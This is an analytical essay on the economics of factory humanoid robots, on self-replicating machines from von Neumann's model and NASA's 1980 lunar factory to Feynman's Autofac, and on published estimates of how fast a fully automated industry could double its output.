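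Some slow robots can also make economic sense. Suppose a machine tool cuts each housing for 180 seconds. A person who takes 15 seconds to load it produces one housing every 195 seconds, while a robot that takes 40 seconds produces one every 220, so hourly output is only 11% lower with the robot. If people run the machine for 16 hours a day and the robot can run it for 20, the robot finishes about 327 housings a day and the people about 295. But if cutting took only 20 seconds, hourly output would be 42% lower with the robot, and the four extra hours wouldn't come close to making up the difference.

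Long hours also help UBTech's robots. At 50% of a worker's productivity, a robot needs 16 hours to match one eight-hour shift. At 30%, it can't match the shift even running 24 hours a day. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% might be enough for factories because robots don't need breaks or holidays. That seems right for a station that works on its own, but on a line with a fixed takt time, a robot at 80% of the required speed slows the whole line.

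The makers' case for humanoids is strongest at small manufacturers that change products too often for fixed automation. City News Service notes that people still do most of the loading at these firms, and that ordinary robot arms also have trouble with soft packages. Such a firm may be unable to find a worker, so even a humanoid that takes 40 seconds could be useful. But the robot would have to be cheap to switch between products, and the trials haven't shown that it is.

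Some buyers mainly want data. On City News Service's rough scale, training in simulation gets a model to a score between 30 and 60, and practice at training sites gets it to about 80, but success rates above 98% require data from the production line itself. A slow robot that records oil stains, bad light and crooked parts can therefore be a reasonable purchase even if it costs more than a worker. It pays off only if later robots are much better, and the robot's maker may benefit more from the data than the factory does.

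Sceptics reply that pilots are cheap and often don't lead to wider use. Wang said many of the deployments people see are at the concept or demonstration stage. MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a German think tank that studies China, likewise describes humanoids as in an early phase of prototyping. When UBTech announced an agreement with Airbus, Airbus said the work was in "a very early concept testing phase". Siemens and Humanoid completed their trial successfully but gave no timetable for a wider rollout.

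Repeat orders are a better test of reliability than first orders, because a customer that has used the robots knows how often they stop. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but they depend on contractual milestones. GXO's decision to expand its use of Digit seems more informative. It has worked with the robot since a pilot in late 2023, and in October 2026 it announced plans to bring Digit to two more sites, starting with the current model in early 2027. Both are logistics sites, and no carmaker has yet announced a comparable expansion after years of use.

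## Machines that build machines

If robots become good enough for ordinary factory work, they could also work in the factories that make robots. The number of robots could then grow without a matching increase in human labour. As of late 2026, this is only partly happening. Robots have helped to make other robots since 1981, but people and outside suppliers still provide much of the labour and parts, and nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials.

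### More machines, cheaper machines, better machines

In the full loop, machines make parts and other machines assemble them into new machines. Once the new machines are working, engineers use their data and breakdowns to improve the next design, as Figure did when it redesigned the forearm that kept breaking on its robots at BMW.

People who talk about robots "building themselves" often merge three gains that have different limits. One is growth in the number of robots. If a company's 100 robots build 50 more a year and each robot lasts three years, about 33 retire in the first year and the fleet grows by about 17. As long as the new robots also make robots, output rises with the size of the fleet. This growth continues only while the company can get enough parts, power and floor space.

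Robots may also get cheaper, because the company no longer pays people for the steps that robots have taken over. But the saving can't exceed what those steps cost. If assembly labour made up 10% of the price of a robot, free assembly would make the robot 10% cheaper but wouldn't lower the price of its chips.

Making better robots can help as much as making more of them. If a new design lasts six years instead of three, only about 17 robots retire each year, and the fleet grows by 33 instead of 17 with no increase in production. But wear takes time to appear. Suppose a fleet doubles every six months and every robot contains a gear that wears out after ten months. By the time the first gears fail, about three times as many robots will have the same flaw.

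### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, list the usual reasons for thinking it couldn't. One was that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. Another was that the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

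Von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its own tape into it and switches it on. A tape that had to describe itself as well as the body would never end, but the machine copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape only has to describe the body.

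Von Neumann later proved that self-copying is possible in a mathematical model, a grid of cells each in one of 29 states. He barely addressed whether each generation of machines could be better than the last.

His first model also assumed a ready supply of fairly advanced parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot, and would "reproduce" in seconds. A claim that robots build robots therefore means little unless we know how finished the parts are when they arrive.

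### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team proposed a factory on the Moon that would dig up soil, extract metals and other materials, make its own parts and use them to expand itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the version that grows from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would melt soil to pave a disc 120 metres across, then install machinery for processing chemicals, making parts and assembling them, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would produce its own mass in machinery every year.

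The team picked both numbers instead of deriving them. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and one year was a trial value. Estimates of the seed's power needs ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary call such figures crude and present the design as a proof of principle, which seems fair.

The reason to build machines that copy themselves, despite the difficulty, is exponential growth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plant first doubled in size every year for 12 years, it would be 4,096 times as large and could then make the cells in about a year and a half.

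Freitas and Zachary get even faster growth by having factories work together, so that two of them build the next one in half the time, three in a third, and so on. After 18 years, output would pass 4 billion tons a year, roughly what all human industry produced at the time. If each factory worked only on its own copy, output after 18 years would be about 13 million tons a year, some 300 times less. The faster figure assumes that any job can be divided among any number of machines, but a casting takes just as long to cool, and an endurance test just as long to run, however many machines are available.

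The team also proposed a way to get there in steps, described in the *Feasibility* section of the NASA report. First, a robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Next, the arm would also assemble other useful products. Then the system would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make every part from them, including parts for its own part-making machines. Finally, it would receive only ore and soil. More than forty years later, these steps are still a good way to judge how much a "self-replicating" machine does. In a more recent proposal, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, suggests landing a seed of only 10 tonnes and letting it grow to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

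### The last few per cent

A system with full closure can make everything needed for a copy of itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that this includes all the tools for making its parts, as well as the parts. Freitas and Zachary cite earlier studies which estimated that space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, though those factories were not meant to copy themselves. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

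Even at 95% closure, the supply of the remaining 5% can limit how fast a factory grows. Suppose a factory makes 95% of each robot and buys the rest as a kit. It starts at 1,000 robots a year and could double its output every year. Its suppliers can deliver 100,000 kits a year and expand by 10% annually. In the eighth year of growth, the factory needs 256,000 kits, but the suppliers can deliver only about 214,000. From then on, the factory can grow by only 10% a year.

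If engineers halve the size of the kit so that suppliers can make twice as many, the factory gets about one more year of doubling before its growth falls back to 10%. Higher closure delays the slowdown, but the suppliers still limit growth until the factory can make everything itself or the suppliers grow as fast as it does. The kits hardly matter for the first seven years, though, because a system with partial closure can grow very fast while it is small compared with the industries that supply it.

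Freitas and Zachary's method for calculating closure also shows why the last per cent can be so expensive. For each chemical element:

soil needed per kg of machine = share of the machine / (share of the soil × share recovered)

If 1% of a machine is copper, the soil contains 0.02% copper, and the plant recovers half of that copper, it has to process 100 kg of soil for each kilogram of machine. If 2 kg of soil is enough for everything else, those 2 kg make the plant 99% self-sufficient, and the last 1% takes fifty times as much soil. For this reason, a lunar factory that extracted all 84 elements in common industrial use might need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Designing the machines to do without the rarest elements could cut that time by up to a factor of a thousand.

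RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, ran into the same problem at desktop scale. The printer can make many of its own plastic parts, but its owner still has to buy the motors, circuit boards, heater, metal rods and screws, and assemble everything by hand. Printed parts make up a large share of the printer if simple parts such as brackets are counted, but a much smaller share of the parts that are difficult to make. Any closure figure depends on whether it refers to weight, cost or the number of parts.

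For factory robots, the likely holdouts are much the same as in 1980:

- *Chips* need extremely pure chemicals, very clean rooms and production machines that are among the most complex in the world.
- *Magnets* in strong, compact motors usually contain neodymium, which has to be mined, separated from similar metals and refined. Motors can work without permanent magnets but tend to be heavier for the same torque, which is a real drawback in a humanoid's arm.
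- *Bearings* need hard steel balls that are almost perfectly round, and special machines to grind them.
- *Precision machine tools* make the gears and bearings for robots, and their own guideways and spindles have to be more accurate than most of what they produce.

Chips may be the hardest of these to make, but they are light, and an enormous industry already produces them. Robot makers could probably keep buying them for a long time before supply ran short. Makers of precision gears and machine tools serve much smaller markets, so a rapid rise in robot production might strain them sooner.

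### Robots that already make robots

FANUC, the Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, opened a plant in January 1981 where robots helped to make other robots. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it ran for one or two of its three daily shifts without anyone present. The unattended work was probably mostly machining, with robots loading parts into machine tools. Before the plant opened, FANUC announced plans to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment there in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million after five years with 200. That would be less than a tenth of the usual workforce for such output.

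Freitas and Zachary thought that plants like this might set off "superautomation". Robots would make robots cheaper, people would find more uses for the cheaper robots, and the extra demand would pay for more automation, as had happened with computers. Japan's government had already sponsored a study of a factory with a crew of 10 instead of about 750, and one of the study's goals was "self-reproduction".

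Forty-five years later, robots do help make robots, but the world's stock of industrial robots took about seven years to double. This is good evidence that automating a few steps doesn't start runaway growth. Suppliers still had to make the other parts, and customers had only so many jobs that a programmed arm could do. The growth rate is weaker evidence about robots that could do most jobs, because they would greatly loosen both limits.

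Some humanoid makers want their robots to do more of the work of building robots. When Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, it said its humanoids would carry materials between production lines and help with assembly. Apptronik had announced a similar plan a month earlier with Jabil, a contract manufacturer. Jabil would build Apptronik's Apollo humanoids and try new ones in its own factories, on jobs such as inspection, sorting, gathering parts into kits, bringing them to the line and putting together sub-assemblies. UBTech's Walker S2 can already do some of this work, such as checking quality, though slowly.

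These jobs come at the end of the production chain, after the motors, gears and circuit boards have been made. Even a humanoid that assembled another humanoid without help would have completed only the first step on NASA's scale, and none of these companies appears to have shown that. It would be useful to know what share of all the working hours that go into a new robot is done by other robots, but the companies don't seem to publish this figure even for final assembly.

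### When the loop keeps itself going

A population of robots that makes its own replacements can still shrink, if the robots wear out faster than they add new ones. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, turn this into a condition. The loop keeps growing only if:

(r / δ) × e^(K × a) > 1

Here r is the number of robots that each working robot adds per year, and δ is the share of robots that retire each year. If robots last three years on average, δ is one third. The number of working robots, in billions, is a. K describes feedback, meaning how each robot's productivity changes as the population grows. It is positive if productivity rises, for example because larger factories are more efficient, and negative if productivity falls, perhaps because parts run short.

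Without feedback, K is zero and the condition is r/δ > 1. Since 1/δ is a robot's average life, r/δ is the number of robots that one robot adds before it retires. For a given r, whether the loop keeps going therefore depends only on how long the robots last. If r is 0.5 per year, for example, robots that last three years each add 1.5 others and the population grows, but if they last only one year, each adds 0.5 and the population shrinks unless people keep building more.

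Positive feedback might not make up for a short robot lifespan. The strongest positive feedback in Zaccone and colleagues' uncertainty analysis is a K of 0.1. With that value and a one-year life, the loop could sustain itself only once there were about 7 billion robots. With a K of −0.1 and a three-year life, the robot population would level off at about 4 billion.

Durability matters most when r is low. At an r of 0.5, extending the average life from three years to ten cuts the doubling time from 4.2 years to 1.7. At an r of 2, the same extension cuts it only from 5 months to about 4.4, because robots multiply so fast that few of them are old. Zaccone and colleagues ran 4,096 combinations of assumptions to find the r at which humanoids would match the human population by 2100. Service life, which they varied from 5 to 20 years, affected the result more than any other assumption.

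A robot's service life can be much longer than its mean time between failures (MTBF). A robot that fails every 333 hours may still last for years if someone keeps repairing it. But frequent repairs lower r, because the robot spends less time working and other robots or people have to spend time fixing it.

No production data yet show the values of r, δ or K for humanoids, as Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one humanoid takes 4,000 hours of human work across its whole supply chain, from the mine to the final test. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at 40% of a person's pace does the equivalent of 2,000 human hours, enough to build half a robot, so r would be 0.5. But this only works if robots can do every job in the chain and have enough machinery to do it with. If they can only assemble, they may free up some workers, but they can't add robots on their own. Zaccone and colleagues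 similarly write that full autonomy would require closing several linked production chains.

### A machine shop that copies itself

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), engineer Carl Feynman describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre in each direction that weighs about 50 kg. Most plans for self-copying industry start with something far larger. The Autofac contains a 30 cm robot with two arms, a small mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven, and tools for winding motors and drawing wire. An AI system in a data centre runs it. Once someone supplies 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build a second Autofac in about a month. Between copies, it could earn money by making custom metal parts.

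To estimate the copying time, Feynman starts with an ordinary machine shop. He takes the price of its machines, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as wages. The result is about one year of work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then makes three adjustments. Machines one fifth of the size finish in one fifth of the time, a robot that never rests works four times as many hours, and its clumsiness doubles the time:

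1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

At that rate, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year. A full-size robotic shop would take about half a year to copy itself, so one would become only four in a year. Feynman would therefore let the small machines multiply first and have them build larger ones later.

In theory, the factor of five is right for cutting metal. A part one fifth as long has 1/125 of the volume. A cutter one fifth as wide, cutting one fifth as deep at the same feed speed, removes metal at 1/25 of the rate, so the job takes one fifth of the time. The spindle has to turn five times as fast, and each tooth has to take a chip one fifth as thick. If chips get too thin, the edge rubs instead of cutting, but that is probably manageable at one fifth of normal size.

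Much of a machinist's work isn't cutting, though. In a reply to Feynman, an engineer describes a company that had been trying for more than ten years to fully automate its machining. Its cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But once or twice a shift, an operator had to change the worn cutting inserts and then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to size. In some cells, someone had to clear tangled metal chips every 15 minutes, and chips that got under a part spoiled its alignment.

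Smaller machines don't make these problems five times quicker to solve. The same speck of dirt causes five times the relative error under a part one fifth as large. A shorter arm doesn't make a learned controller react faster. Feynman himself notes that ovens and electric motors don't shrink well, and Freitas and Zachary found that some of the lunar factory's chemical equipment was already close to its minimum size in a 100-ton seed.

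If only half of the machinist's year shrank with the machines, the first factor would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Copying would then take about 16 weeks, and after a year there would be ten Autofacs instead of a thousand. The split is a guess, but it shows how much the five-week estimate depends on nearly everything getting faster.

The estimate of one year may also be too low. The price of a machine tool reflects the specialised factories that made its motors, screws and bearings. Another reader points to a motor's core, made of many thin steel plates that a factory stamps out very quickly but a small shop would have to mill one by one. Feynman thinks he has included the most important special machines but accepts that he may have missed some.

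Another, weaker objection is that each copy would be slightly less precise than the last. Feynman replies that between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers learned to make accurate tools with less accurate ones. For example, rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs can make all three flat, even if none was flat at first.

The need for human help looks more serious. When an Autofac gets stuck, it asks a person for help, and the answer goes to all the others. Feynman hopes that problems per machine will fall faster than the number of machines rises, but admits that he can't prove it. If problems followed the reliability growth curve with an exponent of 0.4, a thousandfold increase in machines and working hours would cut the rate of problems per machine by a factor of about 16, but total requests for help would still rise about 63-fold. To keep requests constant, the exponent would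 have to be 1, and ordinary engineering programmes usually achieve 0.3 to 0.6. AI that learns from every machine at once might exceed that range, but it would have to do so by a wide margin.

Autofacs would also need vitamin parts, which they can't make themselves. By weight, an Autofac needs 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. Even once the machines have their own steel mill and wind power, each new one would need a "starter pack" of electronics, copper wire and similar items, weighing about a kilogram, or 2% of the machine's weight. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. If their number doubles every five weeks, half of the billion starter packs have to arrive in the last five weeks. That is a rate of about 5 billion a year, several times the world's smartphone production. A shortage of starter packs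 would stop the growth long before the Autofacs filled the island.

Feynman expects the project to take many years, but he thinks AI below human level could run something like it. One reader considers the plan infeasible unless the AI has roughly human-level general intelligence or better. Feynman accepts that humanoid robots that gradually take over jobs in existing factories may succeed instead. Those factories are much larger and slower to copy than a shed, but together with their suppliers they already make the chips, magnets and bearings.

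## How fast a fully automated industry could grow with today's methods

Factories and their suppliers can already make everything that goes into a factory, but they need people to do it. If AI and robots could do all of that work, industrial output could probably double every one to two years with today's production methods, after several years of slower growth. The main estimates all assume full automation from the outset, so they don't predict when it will happen.

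### What the estimates take for granted

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts by assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He thinks such an AI could also control robots, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning.

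Binder also argues that robot hardware isn't the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons use them to operate. This is good evidence that a machine can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence that a general-purpose robot can work day and night for years. People mostly used those machines in places they couldn't go themselves, so they were willing to accept high costs and frequent repairs.

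The assumption of full automation is slightly less demanding than it sounds, because the growth rates depend mainly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. AI would have to replace workers such as the mechanic who finds out why a press has stopped, but it hardly matters whether it can replace doctors or babysitters.

Forethought uses "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating growth driven by automated factories that build more and better automated factories. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, and the same caveat applies to every number below.

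### Two quick estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought estimates the initial robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. One method compares a factory's output with the value of its buildings and machines. A $1 billion factory that produces $500 million worth of new factories and machines a year would need two years to double.

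Forethought puts US manufacturing's 2022 output at $2.6 billion and its physical capital at $5.4 billion, so the doubling time is about two years. Both figures should be in trillions, but the misprint doesn't change the doubling time, which depends only on their ratio. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives manufacturing's value added (its output minus the inputs it buys) as $2.6845 trillion that year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values all private nonresidential assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is plausible.

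Forethought then makes several corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But automated factories could run at night, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to outweigh the labour costs. They also think much better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, which brings their estimate to about a year or less. Without the management improvement, the estimate would stay near two years. A improvement that large would require AI to do far more for management than the consultants did in the Indian textile plants.

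The other method asks how soon a humanoid would pay for its own construction:

1. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it is twice as productive per hour as an average worker. It therefore earns $240,000 a year.
3. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Five months is too short, because $100,000 covers only the robot's share of the factory's cost, spread over many years. A robot population that doubles quickly has to pay for whole new factories straight away. If companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, a doubling time of T years makes that part of the robot's cost 10/T times as high. In the extreme case where the whole $100,000 is for factory capital, the robot breaks even when:

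$240,000 × T = $100,000 × 10/T

This gives a T of about two years. If only 30% of the cost is for factory capital, T is about 1.3 years. Forethought estimates one to two years at this stage, which also allows for the extra cost of building factories quickly. It then subtracts the human office work in making a robot, which AI could do, and this brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

This calculation assumes robots are twice as productive per hour as a person, but today's humanoids are far less productive than that. UBTech's Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person. A $100,000 robot that did only one person's work would take two and a half years to earn back its cost, not counting the cost of new factories.

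The note is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. According to the appendix, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those industries relied on human workers, so their growth rate isn't an upper limit for automated industry, but it does show that real supply chains can support doubling about every two years.

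Comparing output with capital also gives very different answers for different industries. US builders added $1,114 billion of value in 2022. They owned only $458 billion of fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of the official data. By this method construction could double in five months, but that leaves out the steel, cement and electricity builders need from industries with far more capital. A better estimate has to include the whole supply chain.

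### From two industries to 398

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in the steel mill makes one tonne of steel a year. Each machine in the machine factory builds one new machine a year, using one tonne of steel. With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each plant, and the economy gains 50 machines a year, a growth rate of 0.5. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 10 of the 50 new machines replace old ones, so the growth rate is 0.4. The doubling time is ln(2) divided by the growth rate, or about 1.7 years.

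The split of machines between the mill and the machine factory greatly affects how many new machines the economy can build. With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the machine factory, it could build only 20 machines a year and would have 60 tonnes of steel left over.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder makes the same calculation for the United States with official input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For each product:

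output = amount used up in making other products + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × stock in use as capital

Binder derives 398 such equations from the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set. If every industry grows at the same rate, only one mix of industries satisfies all the equations with positive outputs, and its growth rate is the maximum possible. Binder also includes the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry depends on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

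In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours the machines run. With free labour and today's working hours, it is 0.61 a year. At "emergency" utilization, it is 0.85. That is the most that plants could produce in something like a wartime mobilization, running around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. If every machine ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

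These rates leave out the extra wear from running longer hours. If all capital wore out in proportion to its output, the emergency rate would fall by about 0.025 and the 168-hour rate by about 0.09. Both changes are small, partly because buildings and pipelines age at about the same speed whether or not they are used.

American data may be a poor guide to China, which installs by far the most industrial robots. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 OECD countries, using a coarser set of 45 industries. He considers the data for Britain and Ireland distorted. Without them, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 years and one year. The United States is at the average of 0.54.

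China isn't in that data, and Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese figures. He expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese production uses more labour, and presumably less machinery, for the same output. This is plausible but untested. The range among rich countries suggests that a different industrial structure could make the doubling time several months longer or shorter, which wouldn't change the general conclusion.

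Binder then adds the main costs one at a time. The table shows the growth rate and corresponding doubling time at emergency utilization, with the doubling time at today's working hours for comparison.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time, emergency utilization | Doubling time, today's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months |
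| Plus robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 15 months |
| Plus higher mining and energy costs | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months |

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year is similar to Binder's, but not fully independent of it. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and Davidson commented on Binder's work.

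### What it costs to replace the workers

Robots and computing lower the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79, which seems surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a humanoid body costs $30,000 and works nearly every hour of the year. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

The price is a guess at what humanoids would cost if they were mass-produced. Full-size humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, though the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. Binder argues that humanoids could become much cheaper because they contain the same kinds of parts as a car, and fewer of them. But humanoids also need dozens of precision gears and hands that can grip a casting, which cars don't.

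The amount of work each robot does matters as much as its price. Binder assumes a robot that replaces about four people because it works at a person's pace and hardly ever stops. If a robot instead cost $100,000 and worked 5,000 hours a year at 40% of a person's pace, it would replace one person, and the robot capital needed per worker replaced would be about 13 times as high as Binder assumes.

He tested something close to this. Making both robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which gives a doubling time of 18 months. Raising only the robot cost, by a factor of thirteen, would probably have a similar effect, provided the robots last for several years. So growth could still be fast if robots cost far more than $30,000, but each doubling would take about half a year longer.

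Computing costs are harder to estimate. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations per second. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, partly because it can run around the clock while people work only about 2,000 hours a year. The server would cost $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, or around $3,300 per worker replaced.

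Even with enough money, companies might not be able to expand production of the most advanced chips fast enough, because the plants take years to build. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that investors can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. In the fastest-growing economy he considers, data centres account for only 0.5% of output.

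This reply holds if his computing estimate is about right. Replacing 100 million workers would then take about 770,000 servers with around 6 million chips, a large but not extraordinary order. However, plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. If it took a hundred times as much as he estimates, the same workforce would need over 600 million chips, and the servers would cost about $330,000 per worker, far beyond the tenfold costs that Binder tested.

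His data would also hide part of the problem, because the official capital figures cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so his model gives a chip plant the average capital requirement of its group. Computing needs per task have been falling quickly, so a chip shortage might only slow the first few doublings, but it still looks like the best reason to doubt the small change from 0.85 to 0.79.

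### Poorer ores and slower buildings

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits. In the next row of the table, Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas wells need per unit of output, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70.

Metal depletion explains little of this fall. The average grade of copper ore has dropped from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would push miners to ores of about 0.37%, and they would need about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper. Many users could switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. Depletion would hardly affect iron, the most important metal for machinery.

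Energy matters more, and the table may be too optimistic about it. Binder intends the doubled costs to also cover a switch away from fossil fuels, but his separate calculations give only 0.50 a year for an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants and 0.45 for one powered entirely by solar panels with batteries. Neither figure accounts for construction delays.

Those delays are expensive because an economy that doubles every year loses a lot by waiting. Suppose an economy can produce new capital equal to a fraction a of its existing capital each year, but the new capital takes L years to start working. The capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The growth rate g is therefore:

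g = a·exp(−gL)

Since g is on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to guess and correct. If a is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, a first guess of 1 gives 0.61. Putting 0.61 back in gives 0.74, and after several more rounds the answer settles at about 0.70. If the delay is two years instead, g is about 0.43.

| Delay before new capital works | Growth rate per year (a = 1) | Doubling time |
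|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months |
| Half a year | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Two years | 0.43 | 20 months |

A two-year delay slows growth but doesn't stop it, because the delay reduces the effect of investment by less when the economy grows more slowly. If the economy kept growing at a rate of 1 a year, the delay would reduce that effect by 86%, compared with 57% at the slower rate.

Binder applies the same idea to buildings and equipment separately. In his summary, he assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59. The delay is about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

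One month for equipment may be too short, since Longcheer took four months to get AgiBot's robots into mass production. But a longer delay slows growth only moderately. Raising the equipment delay from about five weeks to six months lowers the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.58, with six months for buildings and without the extra mining and energy costs.

### Who would buy the output?

So far, Binder's economy has reinvested everything it makes. Real economies reinvest far less, and the US consumes about four-fifths of its output. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. This lowers the growth rate to 0.32 per year, a doubling time of 26 months.

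In his August article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving the growth rate of 0.59 would give 28 months, so he seems to have left out construction delays or assumed longer working hours.

In the fastest-growing economy, most of the output is machinery, steel and buildings rather than cars for households, and the buyers are companies building more factories. Their demand answers the common objection that production can't keep doubling unless someone wants the products.

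Those companies still need enough demand to justify building. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings, which would take four years at a growth rate of 0.59 or seven at 0.32. People therefore want enough goods to support several doublings, but they may not be able to pay for them. If robots do most of the work, many people's wages could fall or disappear, and their spending would depend on what they own and what governments give them.

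Competition is the other reason Binder expects high reinvestment. Suppose two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. Governments that fear a rival's industrial strength might keep building well beyond what their citizens want to consume. That is a reasonable prediction for an arms race. Without one, companies would probably stop adding capacity when they could no longer sell its output at a profit, and growth would slow long before it reached any physical limit.

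### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy can't immediately grow at any of these rates because, like the two-industry economy with 80 machines in the steel mill, it has too much capacity in some industries and too little in others. For example, the US has plenty of shops, offices and homes, but they can't be used to make machine tools.

Binder modelled the change for the United States with a simplified set of 71 industries. In the model, households keep consuming what they do now, and a planner directs the rest of the economy's output towards the fastest growth. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and other industries can quickly supply them with more inputs. Energy production grows much more slowly. It is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital, so there is less room to speed it up by diverting resources from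 elsewhere.

Since every industry needs energy, Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. After full automation, energy output takes 2.4 years to double even at emergency utilization, with no construction delays and full reinvestment. With realistic delays, it takes about four years. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to start working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. By then, the mix of industries is close to the mix that grows fastest.

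In a simpler version of the model, a slow start delays this by only several years. The existing economy invests a fixed share of its output in a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1%, output doubles in about twelve. Because the automated sector grows exponentially, starting with a tenth of the investment adds only a few years to the wait.

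According to the model, tearing down shopping centres and reusing their parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most existing buildings and old houses contain little that a factory needs.

The growth in robot numbers, which pass 20 million around the fourth year, is harder to believe. Starting from the 20,000 or so humanoids that Interact Analysis counted for 2025, reaching 20 million would take about ten doublings, or one every five months. This is possible in the model because robots are a tiny part of the economy at first, so even a small share of the machinery and electronics industries could supply a huge increase. But the model divides the economy into 71 broad industries, so it can't represent a shortage of one particular part. It counts makers of precision gears, for example, as part of the machinery industry.

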